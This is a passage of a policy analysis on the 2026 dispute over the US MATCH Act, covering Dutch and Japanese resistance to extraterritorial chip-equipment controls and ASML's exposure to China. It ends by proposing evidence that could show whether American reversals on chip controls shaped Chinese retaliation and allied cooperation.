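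US pressure on allies returned in April 2026, when members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. The bill would require the Commerce Department to apply US controls to allies' equipment if they did not match American limits within 150 days (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised his government's concerns with Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

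On the same trip he signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). So the Dutch were still willing to work with Washington to reduce their dependence on other suppliers, but they resisted one demand that would cost their most valuable listed company a good deal of business.

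Dutch opposition hardened that autumn. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that measures reaching beyond a country's borders were "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. He added that the cabinet was preparing in case the bill passed (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, while Prime Minister Rob Jetten looked for European support (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

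In these reports, the Dutch objections concern sovereignty, ASML's sales and the risk of helping Chinese toolmakers, and none mentions the H20 or the H200. Diplomats might avoid saying that they distrust Washington, but distrust alone can't easily explain the Dutch position. If the Dutch government mainly feared that a president would trade the controls away, a law should have reassured it, because a law is harder for a president to trade away. But the government opposes the law more strongly than it opposed earlier requests.

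Money is a simpler explanation. Stanciuc, citing Politico, puts China at nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. The company can better afford to lose Chinese customers than it could a year ago, since AI demand brought record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. But the bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold.

Japan also makes chipmaking machines and would face the same 150 days. *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (Magnier, 2026) reports that, by July 2026, Tokyo had expected stronger backing from Washington against Chinese retaliation, and that analysts said Washington had held back. That may give Japanese officials more reason to question American support than the sale of some older chips does. Japan has nevertheless kept working with the United States, Britain and other countries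 on AI supply chains, as *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (Nippon.com, 2026) reported in November.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence on China would be the drafting history of its October 2025 controls. The June reversal can't have inspired them if the Commerce Ministry had planned their full scope before the London talks, but it probably did if officials widened the plan afterwards and cited the American concessions. Records of the London talks could also show whether Chinese negotiators asked for the H20 or Washington offered it. Historians may not see either set of records for decades.

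A public test could come sooner if Washington imposed a control that Beijing cares about and kept it in place despite a cut in rare-earth supplies. If China has been learning from American reversals, it should then retaliate less readily the next time. If it retaliates just as readily, its decisions probably depend more on how much retaliation would hurt China. Researchers would have to account for new mines and magnet factories outside China, which would make rare-earth cutoffs less effective regardless of what Beijing had learned.

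To test the effect on allies, researchers would need the dates and outcomes of American requests before and after July 2025. They could compare requests about China with requests about Russia, where Washington did not trade away a control like the one on the H20. If the Dutch and Japanese became slower to agree on China but not on Russia, the reversals would be a plausible cause, provided that the new requests were no more burdensome than the old ones. The MATCH Act would make this comparison harder, because allies that matched American controls to meet its 150-day deadline would reveal little about whether they trust Washington to keep its own.
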